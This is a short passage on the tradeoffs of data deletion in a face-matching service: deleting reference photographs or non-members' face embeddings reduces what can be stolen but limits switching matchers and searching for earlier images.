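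Deleting data also has drawbacks. A service that deletes the reference photographs leaves less for a thief to steal, but it can't easily switch to a new matcher. The search also has to process the faces of people who never joined the list. If the service discards their embeddings at once, it can't use them to look for earlier pictures of someone who joins later, or to find out whom it missed.
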